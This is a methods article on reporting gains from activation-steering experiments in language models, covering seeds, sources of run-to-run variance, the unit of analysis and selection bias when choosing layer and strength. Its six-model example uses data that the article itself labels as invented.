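# Reporting Gains from Steering Interventions with Few Runs: Variance, Seeds and Significance across Model Scales

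## What a steering experiment measures and what counts as a run

A steering intervention changes a language model's internal activations while the model generates text, without changing its weights (the numbers learned in training). Researchers use steering to make a model more truthful, less inclined to flatter its user, or better at some task. They usually report the result as a gain, meaning the steered model's score minus the unsteered model's score. Steering adds almost no computation, but running large models many times requires a lot, so many papers base their reported gain on a few dozen runs spread over several models. The strength of that evidence depends on what varied between the runs, what the experimenters held fixed, and what they counted as one independent observation.

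### From activations to a steering vector

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, adds the update, and passes on the sum. The numbers at any point in this process are the model's activations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in terms of this running sum, called the residual stream. *Talking Heads* traces one case in two models where some layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation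 vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random one, weighted by probability.

Later layers work on whatever the stream contains, so an addition at one layer can alter everything downstream. Contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, is a popular way of deciding what to add. The experimenter collects pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they end with the wanted behaviour. One of Braun's pairs offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Both members contain the same text up to the final letter, which in one is B (take the 10 dollars) and in the other A (wait). The experimenter passes both through the model, records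 the activation at that letter in a chosen layer, and subtracts one from the other. A single difference contains a good deal that is peculiar to the pair. Averaging over many pairs (Braun used 250) mostly cancels the peculiarities and leaves the direction that the pairs share:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_\ell(x_i^+) - h_\ell(x_i^-)\right]$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for prompt $x$, the plus and minus signs mark the two members of a pair, and $N$ is the number of pairs. The result $v$ is the steering vector. During generation the experimenter adds it back at the chosen layer:

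$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The strength $\alpha$ sets how much of the steering vector $v$ is added to the activation $h$. A strength of zero leaves the model unchanged, and a negative value steers it away from the behaviour. If activations had only three numbers, with $h = (2.0, -1.0, 0.5)$ and $v = (0.4, 0, -0.2)$, a strength of 2 would give $h' = h + 2v = (2.8, -1.0, 0.1)$.

The same equation covers procedures that differ in ways a reader needs to know about. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt, while *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds it at every position. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) first rescales the vector to length one, so a strength of 1 there is a different push from a strength of 1 in a paper that uses the raw mean difference. The pairs themselves may also be less clean than the dollar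 example. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that positive and negative prompts often differ in length, syntax or answer format too, in which case the vector carries those differences along with the intended one. (The choice of layer and strength can inflate a gain all by itself, and has its own section below.)

Panickssery and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B Chat on 50 held-out multiple-choice questions per behaviour. The score was the average probability the model gave to the answer matching the behaviour. For corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction from people, the score moved as intended, rising from 0.57 without steering to 0.83 at strength +1 and falling to 0.45 at strength −1. For sycophancy, it fell in both directions, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 at +1 and 0.56 at −1.

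### Arms, runs, seeds and gains

Each condition of the experiment is called an arm, and there must be at least two, an unsteered baseline and a steered arm. A careful design adds at least one more, which steers with a control vector of the same size that lacks the intended meaning. This control shows what any disturbance of that size would do. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of equal length as controls. For the baseline, *From Behavior to Mechanism* keeps the steering setup and sets $\alpha$ to zero, so the two arms differ only in the steering applied.

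A run is one complete pass of one model in one arm over the task set, and it gives one score. If the set holds 50 questions and the model gets 15 right, that run's score is 30 percent. Papers that count each answer as a separate run can make such an experiment look 50 times larger than it was.

Two runs with identical settings will usually differ if the software samples tokens at random. A seed is a number that fixes a random choice, so reusing the seed reproduces the same draw. Different papers use seeds to fix different choices. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), a study of training, the seed fixes the model's initial weights, so each new seed means training another model. In a steering experiment, the seed may fix the sampled tokens, the selection of example pairs, or the order of the tasks. Under greedy decoding, there is no token-sampling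 seed to vary, and rerunning a prompt gives the same answer. *Measured or Real?* (2026) instead varies the wording of the instructions and the order of the answer options. Readers can therefore learn little from "five seeds" unless the paper names the choice that the seeds fix. The next section covers how much each choice contributes to the spread.

Gain is the steered score minus the baseline score for the same model, in percentage points. A rise from 30 to 36 percent is a gain of 6 points. It is also a relative increase of 20 percent, so "a 20% improvement" in an abstract may refer to the same data.

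### The six-model example

The data below are invented to resemble data from a fairly ordinary steering paper. There are six models of different sizes, each with a baseline arm and a steered arm, and three runs per arm, for 36 runs in all. Repeated runs with identical settings have a standard deviation of 4 points.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Baseline (%) | Steered (%) | Gain (points) |
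|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 36 | +6 |
| 3 | 45 | 49 | +4 |
| 8 | 55 | 60 | +5 |
| 14 | 70 | 71 | +1 |
| 32 | 80 | 83 | +3 |
| 70 | 88 | 87 | −1 |

*Six-model example (invented data). Each score is the mean of three runs.*

The six gains average 3 points, with averages of +5 for the three smaller models and +1 for the three larger ones. A careless abstract might report this as "Steering improves performance by 3 points and helps small models most." In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) criticizes a similar sentence, which credits a job-scheduling algorithm with a 60% improvement. Krishnamachari points out that the sentence is consistent with a real advantage, one lucky seed, or an artefact of unrealistic test conditions, so a reader cannot tell which explanation is right.

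### The statistical terms, worked on one model

Suppose the smallest model in the invented example scored 26, 30 and 34 in its baseline runs and 32, 36 and 40 in its steered runs. The baseline mean is 30. The standard deviation describes how far individual runs typically fall from the mean, and for the baseline runs it is $\sqrt{(16+0+16)/2} = 4$ points, where the divisor is one less than the number of runs. The standard error describes how uncertain the mean itself is. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which here is $4/\sqrt{3}$, or 2.3 points. More runs shrink the standard error but leave the standard deviation near 4. The gain is the difference between two means, each with a standard error of 2.3 points, so its own standard error is larger, $\sqrt{2.3^2 + 2.3^2} \approx 3.3$ points.

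A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that would include the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. If the run-to-run standard deviation is already known to be 4, the interval for the gain is 6 ± 1.96 × 3.3, or −0.4 to +12.4 points. If that standard deviation is instead estimated from these six scores alone, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.78, based on Student's t distribution, and the interval widens to −3.1 to +15.1 points.

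The p-value is the probability of a gain at least as far from zero as the one observed, in either direction, if steering did nothing. Here it is about 0.07 with the standard deviation known and 0.14 with it estimated. It is not the probability that steering does nothing, which requires further assumptions to calculate. Statistical power is the probability that the experiment will give a p-value below a chosen threshold, usually 0.05, when a real gain of a stated size exists. With three runs per arm and a known standard deviation of 4 points, the p-value would fall below 0.05 about 45 percent of the time if the true gain were 6 points, and about 15 percent of the time if it were 3 points.

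### Three claims and the unit each one needs

Those calculations all put the number of runs under the square root, and whether that was right depends on the paper's claim. If the task set in the invented example held 50 questions, the experiment would have 1,800 graded answers from 36 runs on 6 models, and an author could use any of those three numbers as the sample size. The unit of analysis is whatever is counted as one independent observation. Choosing too small a unit is pseudoreplication. Krishnamachari gives the example of a student who simulates a million network packets in a single run and reports a tiny standard error for $n = 10^6$.

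The narrowest claim is that the gain holds for this model on these tasks. It covers only a fixed set of questions, so the result can vary only between runs, and the run is the unit of analysis, as in the calculation above for the smallest model. *Topological Steering* (2026), for example, re-ran one selected configuration with five seeds. Its measure of how well the steering direction separates harmful from harmless activations improved every time, and it reported the standard deviation, a standard error of 0.00097 and a t-based interval. This is good practice, but the statistics describe only re-runs of that configuration and give no information about a different model.

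More often authors mean that the gain holds for this model on tasks of this kind, such as arithmetic problems in general rather than only the 50 in the file. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger unseen population. The unit is then the task, so the analyst averages repeated runs into one score per task and arm, then subtracts to get one paired difference per task. Further runs make each difference less noisy but don't increase the number of tasks. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer generated from them as one unit. It estimates that treating the rows as independent would inflate the sample size for one of its measurements more than a hundredfold.

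In Miller's worked example, an evaluation needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference 80 percent of the time with a 5 percent false-positive rate. The example assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, and no sampling noise. Under the same assumptions, 50 questions give a standard error of about 4.7 points. By this rough estimate, the 26-point rise in corrigibility that Panickssery and colleagues found is much larger than the noise, while the 3-point fall in sycophancy is well within it. The estimate of the noise is probably too high, because scores from a steered model and its unsteered version should be more correlated across questions than scores from two unrelated models.

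Early steering papers largely omitted the spread between tasks. Tan, Chanin and colleagues criticised this omission in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), arguing that the lack of error bars may have led to over-optimistic claims. They applied contrastive activation addition to 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions on two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, and measured how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose as the steering strength increased from −1.5 to +1.5. They named this slope steerability, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) still uses it. The slopes varied widely between questions within every behaviour, and on several datasets steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. This was partly because steering worked better on some datasets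 when the target answer happened to be labelled A, and on others when it was labelled B, although the example pairs were balanced between the two.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that two models and one question format are a narrow base. Still, the datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy in the other (a rank correlation of 0.77), so the differences between datasets are probably not a quirk of one model. Braun later looked for causes on 36 such datasets and found that steering was more reliable when the individual pair differences pointed in similar directions. A steering paper can therefore report a positive average gain even if steering worsened results on a large share of the tasks.

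The broadest claim is that the gain holds for models in general, and its unit of analysis is the model. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, gives the example of a researcher who averages 20 runs per model into one mean. The model is then the unit of analysis, even though each model was observed 20 times. On this reading, the invented example has six observations, which are the six gains in the last column of the table, and more runs of the same models would not add to them.

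Lin advises treating results from fewer than five models only as descriptions of those models. Six models barely exceed that minimum, and exceeding it does not guarantee reliable inference. In a discussion of cluster-robust standard errors, *GYROval* (2026) puts the false-positive rate of nominal 5 percent tests at 8 to 12 percent for panels of 11 to 20 models. These standard errors are a common correction for grouped data and need around 50 groups to work well. Six sizes from one developer's family also share most of their training recipe, so they amount to fewer than six independent draws from models in general.

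The claim "Steering improves performance by 3 points" doesn't specify a model or kind of task, so by default it covers all of them. The claim that steering "helps small models most" is even harder to support, because it depends on differences between gains, each of which has a standard error of 3.3 points from run-to-run variation alone.

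## Where the variation between runs comes from and how to measure it

In the invented six-model example, repeated runs with identical settings have a standard deviation of 4 points. In a real experiment, several random choices can contribute to that figure, but only if they change between runs. Three runs that share one steering vector, one grader and one set of tasks can have similar scores that are all too high or all too low. To measure the effect of one choice, an experimenter has to make it again, keep everything else fixed, and see how much the score changes.

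### Sampled tokens

Token sampling is the easiest source of variation to measure, because it only requires rerunning the same model on the same tasks with a new sampling seed. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, using 20 seeds for each of nine models on three sets of mathematics problems. Two of the sets are very small. AIME'24, for example, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

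Their text puts the standard deviation among seeds at 5 to 15 points, but the upper end can't be right. If a model solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ and samples its answers independently, the standard deviation of a run's score over $N$ tasks is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{N}}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. For 30 problems that is 9.1 points at most, so the 15 is probably the distance between the best and worst seeds. The same authors' main results table, based on ten seeds per model, has standard deviations on AIME'24 mostly between 3 and 7 points and never above 8.9. On MATH500, with 500 problems and three seeds, most are below 2.

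The ceiling can also help check other people's results. One model in that table averages 12 percent on MATH500 with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, but independent sampling would produce at most about 1.5. Either the figure is a mistake or something that affects many answers at once changed between those runs.

Averaging reduces sampling noise at roughly the expected rate. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* that the standard deviation of their average score on AIME 2024 was 1.8, 1.2 and 0.7 points with 16, 32 and 64 samples per problem. These are standard errors in the sense used here, because they describe an average. Multiplying each by the square root of the number of samples gives a single-run standard deviation of 5.6 to 7.2 points, in line with the ten-seed figures above. Going from 16 to 64 samples should have halved the standard error from 1.8 to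 0.9 points. The reported 0.7 is a little low, most likely because standard deviations are themselves estimated, often imprecisely.

### Numerical differences at temperature zero

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most probable one (greedy decoding). Rerunning a prompt can still give a different answer if the arithmetic differs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digit of the sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0, whose sum in the common 16-bit format BF16 depends on which two numbers the machine adds first. The order can change with the type and number of graphics processors and with the batch size (the number of prompts processed together).

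Rounding can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. In one reported case, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent under one configuration, but 46.64 and 46.65 percent under another. The two runs therefore chose different words, and every later token was conditioned on that difference.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On AIME'24, the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation across the combinations of 9.15 points in BF16 and 5.74 in FP16, a more precise 16-bit format. In the 32-bit format FP32, the scores did not vary. AIME'24 has 30 problems, and 9.15 points is about the largest standard deviation that random sampling could produce if the problems were independent. Two ordinary chat models, which write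 much shorter answers, had standard deviations below 2 points on the same problems. On MATH500, the standard deviations of all four models in BF16 were between 0.8 and 1.6 points.

To measure this source of variation, an experimenter can rerun the greedy evaluation with a different batch size or on different processors. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared five computing clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME'24 for one model. Seed variation accounts for some of that difference. With ten seeds per cluster, their usual number for this benchmark, and a seed standard deviation of 6 points, the best and worst of five identical clusters would differ by about 4 points on average. In a steering experiment, both arms should therefore use the same machines, batch size and software. Otherwise, the measured gain includes any fixed difference between machines, and extra runs on the same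 two machines will not average it out.

Setting a seed on a hosted model may not make its output reproducible. Steering requires access to activations, so the steered model normally runs on machines the experimenters control, but the model that grades the outputs often runs on a company's servers. The company decides whether the seed reaches the sampler, batches the request with other customers' requests, and may change the hardware or the model version. Sending the same request twice with the same seed is a quick check. If the answers differ, the runs labelled seeds 1, 2 and 3 can still be three valid repeats, but nobody can reproduce them from the labels. If requests with different seeds keep getting identical long answers at a high temperature, the service may be returning a stored answer, in which case the three runs count as one.

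Using the same seed for the steered and unsteered runs doesn't match their randomness, even on local machines. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that fixing a seed works only for exactly the same model. Once steering changes one token, the remaining random draws apply to different text.

### The example pairs behind the vector

Most steering papers use the same vector, built from one set of example pairs, in every steered run. The standard deviation across runs therefore doesn't include variation from the choice of pairs, even if that variation is large. Measuring it requires drawing new pairs, building a new vector from them, and running the steered arm again.

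Braun measured how much the steering direction varies with the sample of pairs used to compute it. For each of 36 behaviours, he drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs from a set of 500, 25 times per size, and computed the cosine similarity between each subset's vector and the vector from all 500. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For most behaviours it exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150, and it rose faster for behaviours that were easier to steer.

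These figures overstate the method's consistency because the subset's pairs are also in the reference. If the pairs' individual peculiarities are independent and roughly perpendicular to the direction they share, a similarity of 0.9 to the 500-pair vector corresponds to only about 0.76 between two vectors built from separate sets of 100 pairs. The 0.95 at 150 pairs corresponds to about 0.86. Two laboratories that each collected 250 pairs for the same behaviour could expect a similarity of roughly 0.9 between their vectors.

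A change in a vector's direction doesn't necessarily change the gain. Braun also built vectors from seven styles of prompt, and these pointed in distinct directions but steered about equally well on average. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, report that redrawing the examples changed neither their vectors nor the steering effect. Their method has a reason to be stable that a mean difference lacks, because it averages directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations into a fixed dictionary of features, and uses the examples only to choose which features to include. Their result therefore can't be assumed to hold for a plain mean difference, which needs to be tested separately.

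Scores from redrawn vectors also contain sampling noise, which has to be subtracted to isolate the effect of the pairs. To extend the invented example, suppose the smallest model's steered scores had a standard deviation of 5 points when each run used a vector from new pairs, and 4 points when all runs used the same vector. Variances add, so the pairs contribute a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5^2-4^2}=3$ points, none of which would show up in three runs with one vector.

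### The grader and the environment

When a language model grades the outputs, it adds noise of its own. Researchers can measure this noise by having the grader score the same outputs again. The scoring rule can magnify a small change in a rating. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) have GPT-4o-mini rate each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the target concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, then take the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 1, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.2, but if the grader lowers the concept rating from 1 to 0, the score drops to 0.

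Regrading measures only how consistent the grader is. A grader that always scores longer answers higher will do so again on the second pass, and if steering lengthens the answers, this bias adds to the measured gain. Detecting the bias requires a different grader or human ratings on a sample of the outputs.

An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task by issuing commands and reading the results, also depends on the environment it works in. A web page may have changed, or a test may time out on a busy machine. The redraw here is a fresh copy of the environment for every run, and without one a file left behind by an earlier run can help or hinder the next. To separate the environment from token sampling, an experimenter can record one run's commands and replay them in several fresh copies. This probably understates the effect, since a live agent would have reacted to the changed results.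 (Measurements on coding agents come in the section on how many runs to make.)

### The choice of tasks

All the variation so far can appear on a fixed set of tasks. Wang separates it from the variation that comes from having picked those tasks. Write $A(x,\epsilon)$ for a model's score on task $x$ with random draw $\epsilon$. The law of total variance splits the variance of that score in two:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A]=\operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]\big]+\operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

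The left side is the total variance for a random task and a random answer. The data variance, $\operatorname{Var}_x[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]]$, measures how much the model's average score differs from task to task. The prediction variance, $\operatorname{E}_x[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]]$, measures how much the scores of answers to the same task differ, averaged over tasks. Repeated runs reduce the prediction variance's contribution to the uncertainty in an average score, but only adding tasks reduces the data variance's contribution.

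The smallest model in the invented example has a baseline of 30 percent. If it is tested on 50 tasks, each scored right or wrong, the total variance per answer is $0.3\times0.7=0.21$. A run-to-run standard deviation of 4 points means a prediction variance of $50\times0.04^2=0.08$, which leaves 0.13 for the data variance. Dividing each variance by 50 and taking the square root gives the standard errors for one run, which are 4.0 points from the answers, 5.1 from the tasks and 6.5 in total. Averaging three runs lowers the total to 5.6 points and averaging thirty lowers it to about 5.2, but more runs cannot lower it below the 5.1 points that come from the tasks.

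In an example from Wang, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions without randomness. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning them gives the same scores, so the standard deviation between runs is zero. But with a different 100 questions of the same kind, each score would typically move by about 5 points, so the 2-point lead is very little evidence that the second model is better.

Differences in task difficulty matter less for a steering gain, because both arms face the same tasks and much of the difference cancels (see the section on testing within one model). But the gain itself still varies from task to task. Suppose the true gains on the 50 invented tasks have a standard deviation of 25 points around their average. That contributes a standard error of $25/\sqrt{50}$, or 3.5 points, which combines in quadrature with the 3.3 points from sampling with three runs per arm to give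 a total of 4.8. Ten times as many runs would reduce the total only to 3.7. Such a spread is quite plausible, given how unevenly steering worked across questions in the tests by Tan and colleagues.

Lowering the temperature makes runs agree more closely, but it doesn't make the result more certain for new tasks. Wang compared pairs of models at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 on CRUXEval, a benchmark of questions about code. The prediction noise was larger than the data noise at 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total noise stayed about the same.

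A report can leave out the data variance when its claims cover only the tasks tested. Wang's examples are a driving test whose questions are public and a list of specific open problems. In steering, a company might care only about changing a model's answers to 40 fixed prompts. Leaving out the data variance is also a reasonable approximation when the data variance of the difference is small. Wang found this for two training runs of a coding model that started from the same checkpoint, where the data standard error was about a sixth of the prediction standard error. A steered model and its baseline are also closely related, so the same may hold for some interventions. It has to be measured for each one, though, and the results of Tan and colleagues suggest that the data variance is often not small.

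Jin and colleagues trained a small network that steers a model by moving activations along a learned path instead of adding a fixed vector. They tested it on Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT with 100 concepts, 10 prompts per concept and one answer per prompt. On the 0-to-2 scale, scores had a standard deviation of 0.427 within a concept and 0.241 between the concepts' averages. The within-concept figure combines variation from the choice of prompt and from token sampling, and one answer per prompt is too few to separate them. The 0.241 also includes noise from averaging only 10 answers per concept, about $0.427/\sqrt{10}=0.135$. Subtracting the variance of that noise leaves a standard deviation of roughly 0.20.

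The standard error over 100 concepts is 0.024, and unlimited prompts and answers for the same concepts would lower it only to 0.020, so answers per concept do not matter most, even though 0.427 is the larger number. Jin and colleagues also checked how much the choice of concepts matters by scoring five subsets of 100 out of 500 concepts, and the averages ranged from 0.994 to 1.023. The subsets probably overlap, although they are described as disjoint, because five disjoint subsets would have to average the full set's 1.003 and these average 1.010. Overlap would make the subsets look slightly more alike than new samples of concepts would.

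### How badly a few runs estimate the standard deviation

After deciding what to redraw, an experimenter has to estimate the spread from a few scores. If the scores are normally distributed, multiplying the estimated standard deviation by the factors below gives the ends of the 95% interval for the true standard deviation.

| Runs | Multiply the estimate by | Interval if the estimate is 4 points |
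|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 2.1 to 25 points |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 2.4 to 11.5 points |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 3.2 to 5.4 points |

An error bar from three runs is nearly useless by itself, because three scores can fall close together by chance and make the error bar tiny. A paper that reports many sets of three runs will contain several of these misleadingly small error bars.

Recording the result of every task in every run makes the estimate of the variance between runs much more precise, without requiring more runs. Let $s_i^2$ be the variance of task $i$'s scores across $K$ runs, with $K-1$ as the divisor. The average of the $s_i^2$ estimates the prediction variance, and dividing it by the number of tasks gives the variance of a run's score. Wang simulated 5 runs of 100 questions, with each answer a fair coin toss. The variance estimate based on the five overall scores had about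 500 times the variance of the one based on the individual answers. Fair coins are a favourable case, and the factor is nearer 30 for questions with a 10 percent chance of success. In the invented example, if 17 of the 50 tasks are uncertain and the model always passes or always fails the rest, three runs would give the standard deviation to within about 15 percent.

The same table of results gives the data variance, which is the variance of the task averages minus $1/K$ times the prediction variance. In Wang's test on differences between models on MATH500, with five answers per question, the estimate without this subtraction was about 70 percent off even with 2,000 questions.

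The task-by-task method assumes that the random draws affect each task separately. This is true of sampled tokens, but a new steering vector, a new grader version or an overloaded server shifts many tasks together, and the method then misses most of the variation in the overall score. Variation from those sources has to be estimated from the run scores, with the wide intervals in the table. If the run scores vary far more than the task-by-task estimate predicts, the runs differ in something besides sampled tokens.

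### Pooling across models

Another remedy is to average the variances from several models and arms. The six-model example has 12 groups of three runs. Each group contributes two degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information about the spread), for a total of 24. A pooled standard deviation of 4 points then has an interval of 3.1 to 5.6, nearly as narrow as from 30 runs of one model. Pooling also lowers the multiplier for the 95% interval of a single model's gain from 2.78, when only that model's six scores are used, to 2.06.

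Pooling assumes that every group has the same true standard deviation. Published differences in standard deviation are weak evidence against this, because estimates from ten seeds can vary widely by chance. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested ten 1.5-billion-parameter models from one family, and the standard deviations on AIME'24 range from 3.3 to 7.7 points. If all ten models shared the pooled value of 5.4, 95 percent of ten-seed estimates would fall between 3.0 and 7.9.

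Those models score within 13 points of one another, however, while the six invented ones are more spread out. Wang found that the beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$ describes how success rates vary across a benchmark's questions for a model with average score $p$. This implies a run-to-run standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/(2N)}$ on $N$ questions. For the ten AIME'24 models this gives 6.0 points, close to the observed 5.4. For 50 tasks it gives 4.6 points at a score of 30 percent, 5.0 at 55 percent and 3.2 at 88 percent. A pooled 4 points would then make the error bars too narrow for the 8-billion model and too wide for the 70-billion one, and a claim about model size depends on those error bars being right. A better procedure is to divide each group's variance by $p(1-p)$, pool the ratios, and multiply the result by each model's own $p(1-p)$ to get its variance. Wang notes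 exceptions, including multiple-choice tests on which a model scores near chance.

The steered arm may also be noisier than the baseline, for instance because strong steering sometimes garbles the text. Pooling the six baseline groups and the six steered groups separately is a sensible check, but not a sensitive one. With 12 degrees of freedom on each side, the two estimated standard deviations have to differ by a factor of about 1.8 to be significantly different at the 5 percent level. Pooling also can't reveal the effect of anything that all the runs share. If the vectors for all six models came from one set of example pairs, the 36 runs can't show how a different set would have changed the gains.

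## Fixing the layer, the strength and the controls before the counted runs

Each of the 36 runs in the invented six-model example used a chosen layer and strength, which together are the intervention's operating point. Experimenters usually find an operating point by trying a grid of settings and keeping the one that scores highest. If they then report that winning score, the gain will be too large on average. Error bars from repeated runs won't reveal this, because they measure only the spread at the chosen setting and not the effect of searching for it.

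### The best of many settings

Suppose steering has no effect on one of the invented models. The experimenter tries 20 settings with three runs each and compares them all with the same three baseline runs. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 4 points, each steered mean has a standard error of $4/\sqrt{3}$, or 2.3 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best setting has an expected "gain" of

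$$1.87\times\frac{4}{\sqrt{3}}\approx 4.3\text{ points}$$

Noise in the shared baseline doesn't change this average, because it shifts all 20 gains equally and the upward and downward shifts average out. An analyst who ignored the search would call any gain above 1.96 × 3.3 = 6.4 points significant. If steering does nothing, a setting fixed in advance exceeds this threshold 2.5 percent of the time, and the best of 20 exceeds it about 21 percent of the time.

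Averaging over models doesn't remove the bias from selecting the best setting. If the experimenter picks the best of 20 settings separately for each of the six models, every model has an expected gain of 4.3 points with no true effect, and so does their average. The standard error of that average is only about 1.3 points, so an intervention with no effect would typically appear more than three standard errors above zero. The average gain in the invented example is 3 points, less than selection alone could produce. Selection can also create a trend with model size, because it inflates noisier scores more. With the standard deviations from Wang's approximation for 50 tasks, the expected best gain is 5.0 points for the smallest model, which scores 30 percent, and 3.4 points for the largest, which scores 88 percent.

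Trying fewer settings reduces the bias slowly, from 5.8 points with 100 settings to 4.3 with 20 and 2.7 with 5. These figures assume that the noise is independent across settings, which is often not quite true. Two neighbouring strengths may produce many of the same answers, especially under greedy decoding. If all 20 settings shared half of the noise variance, the bias would fall from 4.3 to 3.0 points.

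Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the general result. They study systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of tasks, but the mathematics applies equally to a grid of steering settings. Suppose the true gains of $K$ settings are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and each measurement has an independent error with standard deviation $e$. Slightly rearranged, their formula for how much the measured gain of the best-looking setting exceeds its true gain, on average, is

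$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws (1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 1.87 for 20). With $s=0$ and $e=2.3$ it gives the 4.3 points above. If the settings' true gains also have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the best-looking of 20 settings leads the average setting by 6.1 points, and half of that lead is real. If the true gains differ far more than the noise does, the bias nearly disappears.

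In a pre-registered study, Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite instructions for up to 20 rounds, with four candidates per round, always scored on the same items. The final score on those items exceeded accuracy on 600 unused items by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The bias was equally clear when a newer model started from an already good instruction. With 16 selection items, the reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while accuracy on the unused items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. Most steering searches are less biased than this because they choose once from a grid instead of reusing the same items round after round.

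### Separate data for each choice

The remedy is to make every choice on data that the final test doesn't use. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) does this for contrastive activation addition. It covers seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility, and four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The procedure has four steps.

1. Build the vector. Raj divides each behaviour's examples once into a construction set, a validation set and a test set. For sycophancy these hold 900, 300 and 300 examples, and for corrigibility 204, 68 and 68. Only the construction set goes into the steering vectors, one for each layer.
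2. Choose the layer on the validation set. A quick scan at strengths of −1 and +1 finds the most responsive layer. Raj then tries nine strengths from −2 to +2 at each of nine layers around it, and keeps the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions.
3. Choose the strength at that layer, under a limit on lost capability. Raj measures the change in accuracy on about 1,500 questions from each of three benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science and common sense. A strength is admissible only if the lower confidence bound on the change is above the limit (−1, −3 or −5 points) for all three. The winner is the admissible strength with the largest behavioural gain on the validation set. Zero is always admissible, so the unsteered model can win.
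4. Freeze everything and test it on the behavioural test set and on new questions from the three benchmarks. The intervention survives if the lower confidence bound on its gain is above zero and it meets the capability limit again. If it fails, Raj records the failure and doesn't choose another setting.

The last rule matters because trying the runner-up after a failure turns the test set into another selection set. If each attempt has a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts passes is 22 percent.

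The behavioural gains held up very well on the test sets. Over 109 distinct operating points, the average gain was 0.125 on the validation sets and 0.124 on the test sets, on a scale where 1 is certainty of the target answer. The rank correlation between the two was 0.945. The formula above suggests that selection did little harm because the gains were large and varied a lot, while the noise was small. The noise was small because Raj scored the model's answer probabilities directly, without sampling text. The result therefore gives little reason to trust a gain of 3 points measured from three sampled runs.

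Capability was more fragile. Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions make 56 combinations at each limit.

| Limit on lost accuracy | Combinations with a nonzero strength | Survived the final test | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

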